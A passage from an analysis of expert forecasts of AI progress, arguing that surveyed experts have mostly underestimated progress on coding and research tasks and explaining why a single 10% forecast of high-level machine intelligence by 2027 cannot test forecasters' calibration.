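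The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did worse than AI Digest's readers. Progress passed the panel's median forecast for hard programming problems almost immediately, and the institute has since concluded that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel resembles ESPAI's respondents more than AI Digest's readers do, because the institute chose its members for their expertise rather than their interest in rapid progress. The surveys' records suggest that experts without a special interest in AI progress tend to underestimate AI on coding, text and mathematics. This makes ESPAI's late dates for research tasks doubtful, but the records cover at most a decade, and most of the errors concern tasks with clear right answers.

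### Research tasks and the researcher's job

People who take the late date for automating the job of AI researcher at face value can accept all of this, because they expect the whole job to be automated later than its separate tasks. Their view is consistent with AI reaching every milestone in the table above by 2030, as long as some part of the job remains unautomated.

Epoch AI supports part of this defence. It notes that RE-Bench problems are "clean", with quick feedback and few things going on at once, whereas real AI research involves many parallel efforts and millions of lines of code. A high score does not show that machines can automate AI research. Chan and colleagues also accept that success on benchmarks may not speed up work. Kirgis and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale, when agents did all the engineering but produced studies that the original authors would not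 accept.

Chan and colleagues cite results in the part of research that people usually consider hardest to automate. In some situations, AI systems now predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed and which next step is worth taking, and they have found better solutions than people did to a problem in AI safety research. These results leave out many situations, and predicting which of several ideas will work is easier than thinking of a new one. But even if judgement is the remaining difficulty, as a defender of the surveys' forecasts might argue, machines may acquire it piece by piece, as they acquired coding. In 2023 the best systems could complete only tasks that take an expert seconds, and they now complete some that take days.

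The forecast for the job of AI researcher is therefore still untested. The same people's forecasts for research tasks have mostly been too late, which is a reason to suspect that their forecast for the job is too late as well. It is impossible to infer from the tasks how much too late it is, because nobody knows how long the gap will be between automating the last research task and automating the job.

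### The 10% chance of HLMI by 2027

Survey respondents in 2016 gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and it did not arrive by then. Respondents in 2023 gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.

Whether or not HLMI arrives by the end of 2027, the result can't show much about the people who made the forecast. Suppose one group had given it a 10% chance and another 1%. If HLMI doesn't arrive, the first group will have given that result a 90% chance and the second 99%, which is hardly a reason to prefer either. If it does arrive, the first group will deserve much more credit for having given it ten times the probability, but one success still won't prove that 10% was the right number. Checking whether 10% forecasts are accurate requires many of them, about a tenth of which should come true. The 1,714 people who answered the question in 2023 all forecast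 the same event, so 2027 will provide only one outcome.
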